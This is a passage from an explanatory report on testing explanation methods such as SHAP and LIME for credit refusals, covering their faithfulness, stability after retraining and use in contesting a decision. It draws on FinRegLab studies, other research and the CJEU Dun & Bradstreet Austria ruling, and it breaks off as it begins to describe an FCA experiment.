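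The seven companies were Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Six of them joined the part of the study on adverse action notices. Five of the six gave reasons for individual refusals, and the sixth only looked for ways applicants could win approval later. The researchers added four open-source tools, which made nine sets of reasons to compare. To protect the companies, the paper does not link results to names, so a lender can learn which methods worked but not which vendor to hire.

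### The applicants and the models

One of the three national credit bureaus supplied records of people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether an applicant would go bankrupt, fall seriously behind on any credit card or have a card debt written off within two years of opening the new card. About 15% of the applicants with a known outcome met at least one of these conditions.

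The researchers built four models. Two were simple and used 44 features: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a small neural network. The other two were complex and used all 652 features: a larger neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The added complexity improved accuracy. Given one applicant who later defaulted and one who did not, XGBoost assigned the defaulter the higher risk 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

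The researchers counted an applicant as refused if the predicted default risk was above 10%. They drew 3,000 people at random from those XGBoost would refuse, and each tool had to identify four features that drove each refusal. They chose four because official guidance discourages longer lists. They used the same 3,000 people for every model, although another model might have predicted a risk below 10% for some of them.

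The study tested whether each tool picks the right features, so a lender would have to test the wording of the notice separately. The credit bureau insisted on hiding some feature names from the companies, so they could not use their knowledge of lending to weed out odd reasons or to turn features into phrases an applicant would recognise. Few of the companies offered that translation service anyway. The models were also less refined than a real lender's, which would have gone through many more rounds of testing and revision.

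### Testing reasons without an answer key

Blattner and Spiess compared the tools with each other and with features chosen without any explanation tool, because no one could write down the four correct reasons for a refusal by a model with 652 interacting features. This lets them show that one tool's reasons had more to do with the refusals than another's, or than random features did, but not that any tool found the most important reasons.

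The researchers used two tests of faithfulness, which they call fidelity. The nearest-neighbour test checks whether the model also refuses another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four features named in the explanation. Suppose a tool explains a refusal by 85% utilisation, three recent inquiries, two missed payments and a 14-month credit history. The tester finds someone with nearly the same four values. If the model approves that person, something other than those four features must have made the difference. If the tool is faithful, the model should therefore approve few of these neighbours. For comparison, the researchers also matched applicants on four random features.

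In the perturbation test, the tester improves the four named features and runs the model again. The tester changes each numerical feature by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies among applicants, but never beyond the values found in the data. If the features caused the refusal, the predicted risk should fall, and by more than when the tester changes other features. The researchers made this comparison twice, once with four random features and once with the four features most closely correlated with the named ones.

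These tests resemble two measures from the previous section. Like sufficiency, the nearest-neighbour test keeps only the named features, and like comprehensiveness, the perturbation test changes only those features. An advantage of the nearest-neighbour test is that every neighbour is a real person, so the model never has to score an impossible record, such as one with a high card balance and no card.

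A test that uses real neighbours can also pass a tool that names the wrong feature. Suppose a model relies on payments that were 90 days late and ignores those that were 60 days late, but the tool names the 60-day feature. Most people who match the applicant on one feature will roughly match on the other, so the model will refuse them and the tool will pass. The correlated comparator can catch this mistake, because improving the 90-day feature would lower the predicted risk and improving the 60-day feature would not. It is also harder to beat than random features, most of which matter little in a model with 652 features.

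A tool that picked the right feature but got its direction wrong also scored badly on the perturbation test, because each company stated the direction in which its features counted. For yes-or-no features, the main version of the test flipped the value, even if this made the applicant look worse. A second version made only favourable changes, and Blattner and Spiess report similar results.

### Signed SHAP values did best on complex models

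Four of the nine tools, three commercial and one open-source, ranked features by signed SHAP values and named the four features that most raised the applicant's predicted risk. Two tools ranked features by absolute SHAP values, which ignore whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. The other three used LIME. The table gives averages for the signed SHAP and LIME tools, with the range across tools in brackets.

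| | Signed SHAP (4 tools) | LIME (3 tools) | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex models** | | | |
| Neighbours the model approved | 4% (3–6%) | 28% (20–42%) | 33% |
| Change in predicted risk, in percentage points | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Refusals that became approvals | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Neighbours the model approved | 9% (3–17%) | 18% (16–21%) | 27% |
| Change in predicted risk, in percentage points | −7 | −12 | +1 |
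| Refusals that became approvals | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, the signed SHAP tools beat random features in both tests every time. They also beat the correlated features every time, which is better evidence that they had found features the models used. LIME's reasons were hardly better than chance. They beat random features in only 56% of the perturbation comparisons, and improving the features LIME named raised the predicted risk by one point on average. A notice based on such a tool could easily name features that had little to do with the refusal.

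The 33% for random features is the baseline for judging the 4%. The models refused two thirds of the neighbours even when they were matched on random features, so a validator who reported only that "most neighbours were also refused" would not have shown that the explanations did better than chance.

The two tools that ranked by absolute SHAP values fell in between, with 15% and 24% of neighbours approved on the complex models. The missing sign probably explains this. Suppose an applicant's SHAP values, in log-odds of default, are as follows:

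| Feature | SHAP value | Signed rank | Absolute rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of credit history | −0.8 | – | 2 |
| Number of accounts in good standing | −0.6 | – | 3 |
| Utilisation | +0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Inquiries | +0.4 | 3 | 5 |
| Balances | +0.3 | 4 | 6 |

The absolute ranking lists a long credit history and a good number of sound accounts among its four reasons for refusal, although both counted in the applicant's favour. Neighbours who match on those features share the applicant's strengths, so the model approves more of them. In the perturbation test, a feature that is already strong can't be improved much, and flipping a favourable yes-or-no feature makes it unfavourable. On the logistic regression, the absolute rankings held up in the nearest-neighbour test, but changing the features listed in one of them raised the predicted risk by eight points.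 The fault comes from a single setting, so a lender can check for it by counting the notices that list a feature with a negative value.

On the logistic regression, signed SHAP did better than LIME in the nearest-neighbour test, but LIME did better in the perturbation test, where its features lowered the predicted risk by 12 points against 7 for signed SHAP. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME improved because it explains a model by fitting a weighted sum, which suits a model that is already close to one. The previous section gave an artificial example of measures ranking explanations in opposite orders. Something similar happened here with real credit records, and a lender that ran only one of the tests could have chosen a different tool depending on which test it ran.

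The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones, and on the complex models the choice between SHAP and LIME mattered far more than how they were set up. But these groups contain only four, two and three tools, so they show little about how much other versions of SHAP or LIME might vary. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the project, reports that no single tool did best across all the tasks in the study, which also covered discrimination and model risk management.

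Even with the best tools, changing the named features moved the complex models' predictions only slightly. Improving all four features still left 85% or more of the applicants refused. Blattner and Spiess attribute this to the size of the models, in which four features out of hundreds have little effect, and to many of the 3,000 applicants being far above the 10% cut-off. They conclude that a named feature should be read together with the features correlated with it, because a person who starts paying on time improves several entries in their record at once. A perturbation test that changed whole groups of related features would better reflect this, but they did not run one.

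Some companies also explained models they had built themselves from the same data. Across five such models, improving the four named features turned between 11% and 38% of refusals into approvals. Because the models and the tools differed, these figures do not show which tools were better.

### How often the tools agreed

Two tools can both pass these tests and still give an applicant different reasons. Blattner and Spiess measured agreement, which they call consistency, by counting how many of the four features two tools had in common for the same applicant and model. They repeated the count after sorting the features into 14 kinds of information, such as credit utilisation or severe delinquency, and again after sorting them into four types of loan: mortgages, home-equity credit lines, credit cards and a general category. A third grouping combined the two, making 56 groups.

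| Average number of shared reasons out of four | Exact features | 56 groups | 14 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP, logistic regression | 2.38 | 2.60 | 2.71 | 3.17 |
| Signed SHAP, complex models | 1.79 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
| LIME, logistic regression | 1.14 | 2.44 | 2.64 | 3.60 |
| LIME, complex models | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.41 |

Explanation tools have more ways to disagree about the same problem when the model is complex. A simple model may have one feature for late mortgage payments, while a complex one has separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. If one tool names the 30-day feature and another names the 60-day feature, they count as disagreeing, but both would lead to a notice that mentions late mortgage payments.

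Blattner and Spiess conclude that grouping features resolves most of the disagreements among the good tools on complex models, but their figures support this only for the four loan types. Two signed SHAP tools disagreed on an average of 2.21 of the four exact features. The average fell to 1.87 with 56 groups, 1.75 with 14, and below one with the four loan types. The loan types are too broad to be useful, since a high card balance and a missed card payment both count as "credit card". Even poor tools agree when the groups are that broad. On the logistic regression, the LIME tools shared 3.60 reasons, more than the signed SHAP tools did.

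The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that good tools often disagree about features that carry similar information. The researchers measured the correlation between the features that two tools had listed in the same position. On the complex models, it averaged 45 on a scale from 0 to 100 for the signed SHAP tools, compared with 17 for random pairs of features and 13 for LIME. With 14 groups of features, agreement between signed SHAP tools on complex models (2.25) also came close to their exact agreement on the logistic regression (2.38). Blattner and Spiess leave it to later research to classify the remaining disagreements and determine whether they matter for compliance.

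A lender should therefore measure agreement on the reasons it will print in its letters, with features grouped the same way. FinRegLab considers grouping features especially important for complex models, because a single feature out of hundreds explains so little. But a group can hide how features work together. In FinRegLab's example, late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. A notice that gives only "mortgage delinquency" omits the balance, while one that gives both might lead someone to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

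Agreement is also weak evidence that the reasons are right. The four signed SHAP tools use the same method and could share its mistakes, and a good tool should not be expected to agree with one that picks features at random. A more informative result is that, on complex models, tools using the same method to explain the same decision shared fewer than half of their exact reasons. One possible cause is the group of applicants used for comparison, which Blattner and Spiess also left for further research. Sudjianto and Burakov have since shown on simulated records that changing this group can change the leading reason for the same refusal.

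The reasons also depended on the model. When the same signed SHAP tool explained results for the same applicants from XGBoost and the larger neural network, the features it identified overlapped by only 30%. Two models trained on the same data can learn different patterns, and each notice has to describe the model that made the decision, so this difference need not be an error.

### Looking for a path to approval within a year

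The law does not require a notice to tell applicants how to get approved, but many people would like it to. The companies' second task was to find changes, ideally no more than four per applicant, that would lower each of the 3,000 applicants' predicted risk to 10% within 12 months. The researchers told them which features could change in a year and in which direction, and gave them figures on how far each feature usually moved in that time.

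One company improved the four changeable features with the largest SHAP values in equal steps until the model approved the applicant or the changes became unrealistic. Another tried changes to the top six features. A third found groups of approved applicants who resembled the refused one and looked at where that person fell short. The remaining two used automated searches for counterfactual explanations.

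| Model | Average number of changes per applicant | Applicants approved after the changes | Lowest and highest tool | Changes larger than any seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 6% and 100% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 28% and 100% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 7% and 98% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 16% and 73% | 43% |

Some high approval rates relied on unrealistic changes. The tool that got XGBoost to approve 98% of applicants changed an average of 235 features per applicant, too many for anyone to follow as advice. On the logistic regression, one tool reached 100% with only four changes per applicant, but 52% of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen over a year. The rates for the three models other than XGBoost may also be slightly too high, because the 3,000 applicants were people whom XGBoost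 would refuse, and some may have started below 10% on those models.

Changing a few features often failed for the same reasons that the perturbation test produced small effects. Each feature has little weight in a complex model, and some applicants are so far from the cut-off that no realistic change within a year would be enough. Some features also move together, but the companies were not told which ones. For example, if someone's highest utilisation over the past year falls, the average will usually fall too, and ignoring the second change makes a path look less promising than it is. A path can also look too promising, for example if a person pays off a card with a personal loan and the new loan then worsens their score. To predict the result of a change, a lender would need to know what other changes it causes, and credit records alone do not show that.

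The reasons given for a refusal were a poor guide to the changes recommended for reversing it. The researchers compared each company's four reasons with the changes that the same company recommended. The median overlap was two features for the logistic regression and one for each of the other models, and roughly a third of applicants had no overlap. Different companies rarely recommended the same changes. For XGBoost, two companies' recommendations had no feature in common for 88% of applicants. Some of these differences may be between closely related features, since the researchers did not repeat this comparison with related features grouped together.

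A later academic study, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), helps to separate the tools' failings from those of the models. The researchers tested SHAP and LIME, rather than vendors' products, on three public credit datasets. They listed every change a person could make to each feature, excluding impossible ones such as getting younger, and checked which changes would turn a refusal into an approval. They then checked whether the four features named by each method included at least one that could reverse the refusal by itself.

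On a dataset of home-equity loans with a logistic regression, 77.3% of SHAP's lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no feature that could have won approval if changed alone. Much of this was due to the model. Of the applicants it refused, 22.2% could not have won approval by any change, and another 36.8% would have had to change at least two features together, so even a perfect list could have offered a single effective change to only 41.0%. On a smaller German dataset, the problem was mainly due to the explanation method. One change could have won approval for 74.2% of refused applicants, but none of SHAP's lists included a feature that would have worked.

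Restricting the software to features that people can change helped, but on the German data, 65.1% of SHAP's lists still contained nothing that would have reversed the decision. Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by the share of possible changes that lead to approval, and giving no list to people for whom no single change would work. This approach suits a letter of advice but cannot replace the legal notice, because a lender still has to give its reasons to someone who has no way to win approval.

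A letter that names a feature that could reverse the decision may still mislead the applicant if it omits how far that feature must change. In one case from the study, an XGBoost model refused an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved the same person at 66% or below about 50%, but not at 55%. For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only income change that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581. A lender can avoid such cases by building the model so that lower credit utilisation or higher income never raises the predicted risk.

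## Whether reasons stay the same when a credit model is retrained

Lenders retrain their credit models from time to time, usually to include newer data. The new version may refuse the same applicants as the old one but give different reasons. Sometimes the new reasons are right because the model has changed what it relies on. At other times the model behaves much as before and only the explanation has changed. A stability test has to measure how often reasons change and identify the cause.

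### One hundred models trained on the same card data

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's sequence of random choices. The models used data on 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan from April to September 2005 to predict which accounts would default in October. About 22% of the accounts defaulted. The researchers turned each category, such as "two months late in September", into a separate yes-or-no feature, which increased the number of features from 23 to 79.

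The models were almost equally accurate. Given one account that defaulted and one that did not, each model rated the defaulter as riskier between 77.4% and 78.1% of the time. For each model, Lin and Wang summed each feature's absolute SHAP values across all accounts and ranked the features by their totals.

| Feature | Rank across the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 |
| Two months late in September | 1st in 4, 2nd in 93, 3rd in 3 |
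| September bill | 3rd in 56, 4th in 39, 5th in 5 |
| Amount paid in September | 3rd in 29, 4th in 49, 5th to 7th in 22 |
| Amount paid in August | 4th to 9th, most often 5th |
| Used revolving credit in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Eight months late in April | 79th in all 100 |

The features ranked highest and lowest hardly changed position, while those in the middle moved a lot. The stability at the bottom is unsurprising, since the features there include being eight months late in April, which was true of only two of the 30,000 accounts. The features in the middle matter more to applicants than their ranks suggest, because a feature with a modest average effect can still be the main reason for one person's refusal.

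Lin and Wang do not state what the seed controlled. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that the seed has no effect in XGBoost unless the model is set to sample rows or features as it builds its trees. Without such sampling, their 50 models produced identical rankings. The Taiwanese rankings differed, so the seed probably changed either this sampling or the split of accounts into training and test data. If it changed the split, the models learned from partly different accounts.

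### Kendall's W and what it hides

Lin and Wang summarised the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings:

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)},\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

Here m is the number of models and n the number of features. R_i is the sum of feature i's ranks across the models, and R̄ is the average of these sums. When the models rank the features similarly, some sums are very low and others very high, which makes S large. Dividing S by its largest possible value gives a result between 0 and 1.

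Suppose three models rank four features:

| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Inquiries | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Credit age | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

The average sum is 7.5, so S = 12.25 + 6.25 + 6.25 + 12.25 = 37, and W = (12 × 37)/(9 × 60) = 0.82.

W rises to 0.99 if we add six features that barely affect any of the models and always rank fifth to tenth in the same order, even though the models still disagree about the most important feature. The Taiwanese data had many features that applied to almost no one, and their consistently low ranks raise W in the same way.

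Lin and Wang's W was 0.9775. They also report that the rankings agree far more than random ones would, but any models that had learned something from the same data should pass that test. Their rank counts are more informative. The credit limit and the two-month delay were among the top four features in all 100 models, the September bill in 95, and the amount paid in September in 78. These features therefore made up the top four in between 73 and 78 models. Roughly a quarter of the models had a different top four, despite a W of almost 0.98.

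Unimportant features can also make a model look less stable than it is. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained models that used 47 features with different random seeds. Across the full feature ranking, a linear model was more stable than two models built from many decision trees, whose least important features kept changing places. But the tree models had the most stable top five features of all the models tested.

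### Measuring changes for one applicant

The ranking of reasons across all accounts can stay the same after retraining while the reasons for individual applicants change. If retraining moves utilisation from first to third for 100 applicants and from third to first for 100 similar ones, the overall ranking may not change, but 200 people would get a different letter.

A validator can instead compare the four reasons that each version of the model would give the same applicant. With M versions, the average overlap for applicant x is

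$$O(x)=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|T_a(x)\cap T_b(x)|}{4}$$

where T_a(x) is the set of four reasons from version a. If two versions give identical lists and a third shares two reasons with them, the overlap is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67. The validator should report how many applicants fall below a chosen level, since an average over applicants can hide the worst cases. Changes in the first reason need a separate count because the overlap ignores order.

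Reasons for refusal can be compared across versions of the model only for applicants whom every version refuses, which leaves out some of the least stable cases. According to *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), equally good models disagree most about unusual cases close to the decision boundary. The validator should therefore also report how many decisions changed.

Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 10,000 applications and 25 XGBoost models. Five of the eight features were correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime. Among 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason changed with the choice of model for 43.2%, and the top two reasons changed for 71.8%. The most common switch was between salary and bonus. A real refusal letter might list both as "income", so the figures probably overstate how many applicants would notice a change.

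### Four sources of change and their tests

To find out why reasons change, a tester varies one thing at a time.

| Source of change | What the tester varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the explanation method | The explanation tool's seed | Model and applicant |
| Small changes to the input | A detail that should not matter, such as £2 of income | Model, tool and its seed |
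| Retraining on the same data | The training seed | Training data, applicants, tool and its seed |
| Retraining on newer data | The training period | Training settings, applicants, tool and its seed |

**Random sampling.** SHAP software often fills in absent features with values from a random sample of past cases, called the background. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same neural network's prediction for one German loan applicant, a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Savings ranked anywhere from first to fourth and credit history from third to eleventh. No feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs.

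On a larger dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top three features differed between two runs in 49% of comparisons when the background held 100 cases, and in 19% when it held 1,600. Software for tree-based models can avoid this problem by computing SHAP values exactly. LIME also samples at random, and *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) shows that badly chosen settings gave the same borrower a different explanation on every run. Fixing the random seed would make either method repeatable, but the applicant's reasons would still depend on which seed the lender chose.

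When testing small changes to the input, the tester should record how much both the score and the explanation change, because a large change in the score may justify new reasons. The type of model also affects the result. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) used LIME to explain models trained on German credit data, and reported a stability index of 0.79 for a random forest, which averages many separately built trees, and 0.65 for XGBoost.

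**Retraining on the same data.** Caraker and colleagues show why everything except the seed has to stay fixed. They trained 50 models on medical data with 30 features and called a pair of features unstable if the order of the two features reversed in more than 10% of models. They found 162 unstable pairs out of 435 when each seed also changed the split between training and test data, compared with 102 when the split was fixed.

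When a model is retrained on newer data, its explanations can change because the model is different or because the people it scores are different. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) separates these effects with two designs. The first trains one model on the first three months and explains its scores for every later month, so any change must come from the data. The second retrains the model each month before explaining its scores, which adds the effect of updating the model.

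Feature rankings can stay largely the same from one year to the next. In *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk model had the same top five features in 2017 and 2018, and nine of the top ten were the same, although the distribution of credit utilisation had shifted considerably since the training period. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), however, feature rankings shifted while accuracy held steady on multi-year lending data built to imitate economic and demographic change.

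Small changes can also accumulate. Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on artificial data, adding 5% noise each time. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement with the original ranking fell to 0.65 by the tenth round and 0.18 by the thirty-first, then partly recovered. A lender that compares each model only with the previous one could miss this kind of drift, so it should keep an older version for comparison.

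### Telling an unstable explanation from an unstable model

Hwang and colleagues first change the explanation tool's random seed while holding the model fixed, then retrain the model with a different seed while holding the tool's seed fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, but the tool's sampling changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000 records. A lender with unstable reasons therefore cannot assume that the model is the cause.

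Caraker and colleagues ran a similar check on their medical data. When they explained one neural network 20 times, each time with a different background sample of 50 cases, 11% of feature pairs were unstable. The figure rose to 87% when they explained 20 separately trained networks, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

Before either comparison, the tester should generate the explanation twice for the same model and applicant, using the same seed. If the two explanations differ, the seed does not control all the randomness. Hwang and colleagues found this problem in the SHAP software they used, where one setting did not control which combinations of features the tool sampled.

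If the reasons change only when the model does, the tester still has to check that the two models rely on different features. One way is to test each model's list of reasons on both models, measuring how far the predicted risk falls when the named features are replaced. This measure is called comprehensiveness.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Each list lowers the risk more on its own model | The models rely on different features |
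| Both lists work about equally well on both models | Several reasons are nearly tied |
| A model's own list works worse on it than the other list | The explanation is at fault |

The Wells Fargo procedure makes this diagnosis easier, because with a fixed reference applicant it involves no random sampling.

### Why equally accurate models give different reasons

Many models can fit the same data about equally well while using it differently, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) demonstrates this with 10,000 artificial credit scores, computed from a formula with four independent features. The true average contributions are 37.5 points for inquiries, 31.25 for length of history, 25 for utilisation and 24 for missed payments. Several models predicted the scores with low error, but their SHAP values differed and sometimes put the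 features in a different order. Utilisation and missed payments are only one point apart, so a small error can reverse their order.

Correlated features make reversals more likely. XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that when two features carry nearly the same information, whichever one an early tree uses gains an advantage in later trees. The choice barely changes the predictions, but that feature gets most of the SHAP value.

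In *The Attribution Impossibility*, the same researchers trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features reversed their order of importance in more than 10% of the models. But on 32,581 Lending Club loans, age and length of credit history never reversed despite their strong correlation, because age contributed about three times as much.

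Switching to another type of model can change the reasons more than retraining does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases for which all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, two models' feature rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression, which cannot learn how features act in combination unless someone adds those combinations as inputs.

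In Thackshanaramana's study, XGBoost models trained with different seeds agreed perfectly because the seed had no effect. The study used XGBoost's default settings, which sample neither rows nor features, so it compared each model with a copy of itself. The perfect agreement therefore doesn't support the study's further conclusion that retraining within one type of model explains none of the disagreement. Agreement between neural networks of the same design, whose seeds do have an effect, fell below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons.

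A lender choosing between several accurate models can use Thackshanaramana's reliability score to find the refusals whose reasons depend on which model it chooses. The score is the average Spearman correlation between the models' feature rankings for one applicant. When the score for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5.

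### Stable explanations can be wrong, and changed reasons can be right

A tool that gives every refused applicant the same reason would pass every test in this section, and less obvious versions of this problem occur in practice. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background with a small set of typical cases, and repeated runs then agreed much more closely. But on the data from 45,000 borrowers, the top three features differed from those computed with the full background in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For a decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random samples. Using typical cases had changed the group with which the software compared each borrower, so the explanations were stable but no longer based on the original comparison.

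Some changes in the reasons accurately reflect how the model works. If a model uses different weights above and below a certain income, applicants just either side of that income should get different explanations. A lender may object to such a model, but smoothing the explanations would only hide the change in weights. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) similarly argues that when equally accurate models reach the same prediction in different ways, their explanations should differ.

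Caraker and colleagues prove that when equally accurate models rely on features differently, no ranking of those features can be faithful to every model, identical across models and free of ties. Suppose one model relies more on salary than on bonus, and an equally accurate one relies more on bonus. A ranking that is the same for both must be wrong about one of them, unless the two features are tied.

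A reason can be true of the model that made a credit decision even if training with another seed would have produced a different reason. Lin and Wang suggest that a feature with an unstable rank may be unsuitable for an adverse action notice, even if it ranks near the top, but this goes too far because omitting the feature could leave out a principal reason for the decision. Instability is better treated as a warning about the model, since a lender should be uneasy if an arbitrary seed determines the reasons it gives applicants.

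### Averaging models and grouping features

One remedy is to train many models and average their SHAP values, so that arbitrary differences in which correlated features each model relies on tend to cancel out. On the medical data, *First-Mover Bias* reports that averaging models with varied settings raised a stability score from 0.376 for a single model to 0.925, where 1 is perfect. Averaging models that differed only in their random seeds still reached about 0.86. In simulations with highly correlated features, a single much larger model was less stable than an ordinary one.

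The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. Let Δ be the average gap between their SHAP values and σ the standard deviation of that gap across models. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a single model reverses the usual order with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging M models divides σ by √M, so keeping reversals to 5% takes

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

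With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, a single model reverses the order of the two features 31% of the time, and averaging 11 models reduces this to 5%. Many more models are needed when the features are closer in importance. For the least stable pair in the medical data, Caraker and colleagues measured reversals 45% of the time with one model and still 30% of the time with an average of 25.

They also report that averaging across models made the top reason completely stable for their simulated lender. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the simulation had only 25 models, and averaging all of them gives a single answer with nothing to compare it to. A proper test would train another 25 models and compare the two averages.

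Averaging has a more serious problem when it is used for credit notices. If the lender makes its decisions with just one of the models, the averaged ranking may name a factor that this model hardly used, although Caraker and colleagues call the ranking a defensible basis for the reasons. The lender can avoid this by also averaging the models' log-odds to make the decision. Shapley values are weighted sums of model scores, so if every calculation uses the same reference applicant, the averaged Shapley values are exactly those of the averaged model. The reasons are then both steadier and true of the model that refused the applicant, but the lender has to run and validate every model in the group.

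Grouping takes less computation and works with a single model. In simulated data with four groups of five highly correlated features, Caraker and colleagues found that two features from the same group changed places in 48% of comparisons between seeds, compared with fewer than 2% for features from different groups. A letter that named only the group would have avoided almost all of these changes. Unlike the simulated groups, real ones such as utilisation and balances are not independent of each other, so a lender should repeat the overlap test on the grouped reasons it intends to print.

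## Whether loan applicants can spot a wrong decision

A reason given for a decision can accurately describe the model and stay the same after retraining, but not help an applicant notice a mistake. European law ties the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision. A large British experiment measured how well people spot mistakes when given different kinds of explanation.

### The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

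A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. The data protection authority ordered the firm to tell CK about the logic behind the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". Vienna's city council declined to enforce the judgment, so CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to disclose.

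The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's explanation was false. The score the firm gave CK showed very good credit standing, but her actual profile had led to a refusal over a payment of €10 a month. An expert advising the court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have to supply a list of scores computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

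In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose is to let the person express a view on the decision and contest it. The explanation therefore has to be concise and intelligible, and the court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would qualify. A company cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its model is too complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant in the case how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

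A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the court held that EU law rules out this blanket exclusion. Secrecy may therefore limit what an applicant sees, but an authority can still compare the explanation with what the company did.

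The ruling does not prescribe any tests, but a lender could turn its requirements into some.

| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The explanation describes what the company actually did | Compare the score and reasons sent to the applicant with those behind the decision |
| The person can understand which of their data the company used | Ask people to pick out the data used from a longer list |
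| Any change said to alter the result would really do so | Make the change and run the model again |
| The person can check their data | Put a known error in an invented record and count how many people find it |
| The person can contest the decision | Show people right and wrong decisions and count which ones they challenge |

Dun & Bradstreet's explanation would apparently have failed the first test. The fourth requirement comes from the general right to see one's own data, which the court treated as separate from the right to an explanation. An applicant may therefore need both the explanation and a copy of the data to find even one mistake.

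### Whether a counterfactual exposes a mistake

The court's suggestion of a counterfactual works better for some mistakes than for others. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes a hypothetical mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank refuses her because its records wrongly show too high a ratio of debt to income, perhaps because of a clerical error or outdated data. If the bank tells her that it would have approved a ratio below 40%, she can discover the mistake only by calculating her own ratio and seeing that it is already lower. If the bank instead tells her what deposit would have won approval, this explanation may be equally true of the model, but it gives her no reason to check the ratio. Printing the recorded ratio in the letter would make the mistake easier to see.

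Mistakes in the model's logic are harder to establish. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes a refused loan applicant whose explanation suggests that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, when she would expect the opposite. This may mean that the model gets some similar applicants wrong. But most models make some errors, so the explanation is very weak evidence that her own refusal was a mistake.

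Experts consulted for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what EU data protection law requires, saw explanations of a bank's automated decision. They generally found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and inadequate for contesting the decision. This is a professional opinion about what applicants could do, so an experiment is still needed to find out what they actually do.

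### An experiment with 8,860 people

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, published such an experiment three days before the European ruling. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and randomly gave each person one of four explanations.

| Explanation | Contents |
|---|---|
| Full data list | All six features available to the algorithm, whether or not it used them, with their sources and the averages for past applicants |
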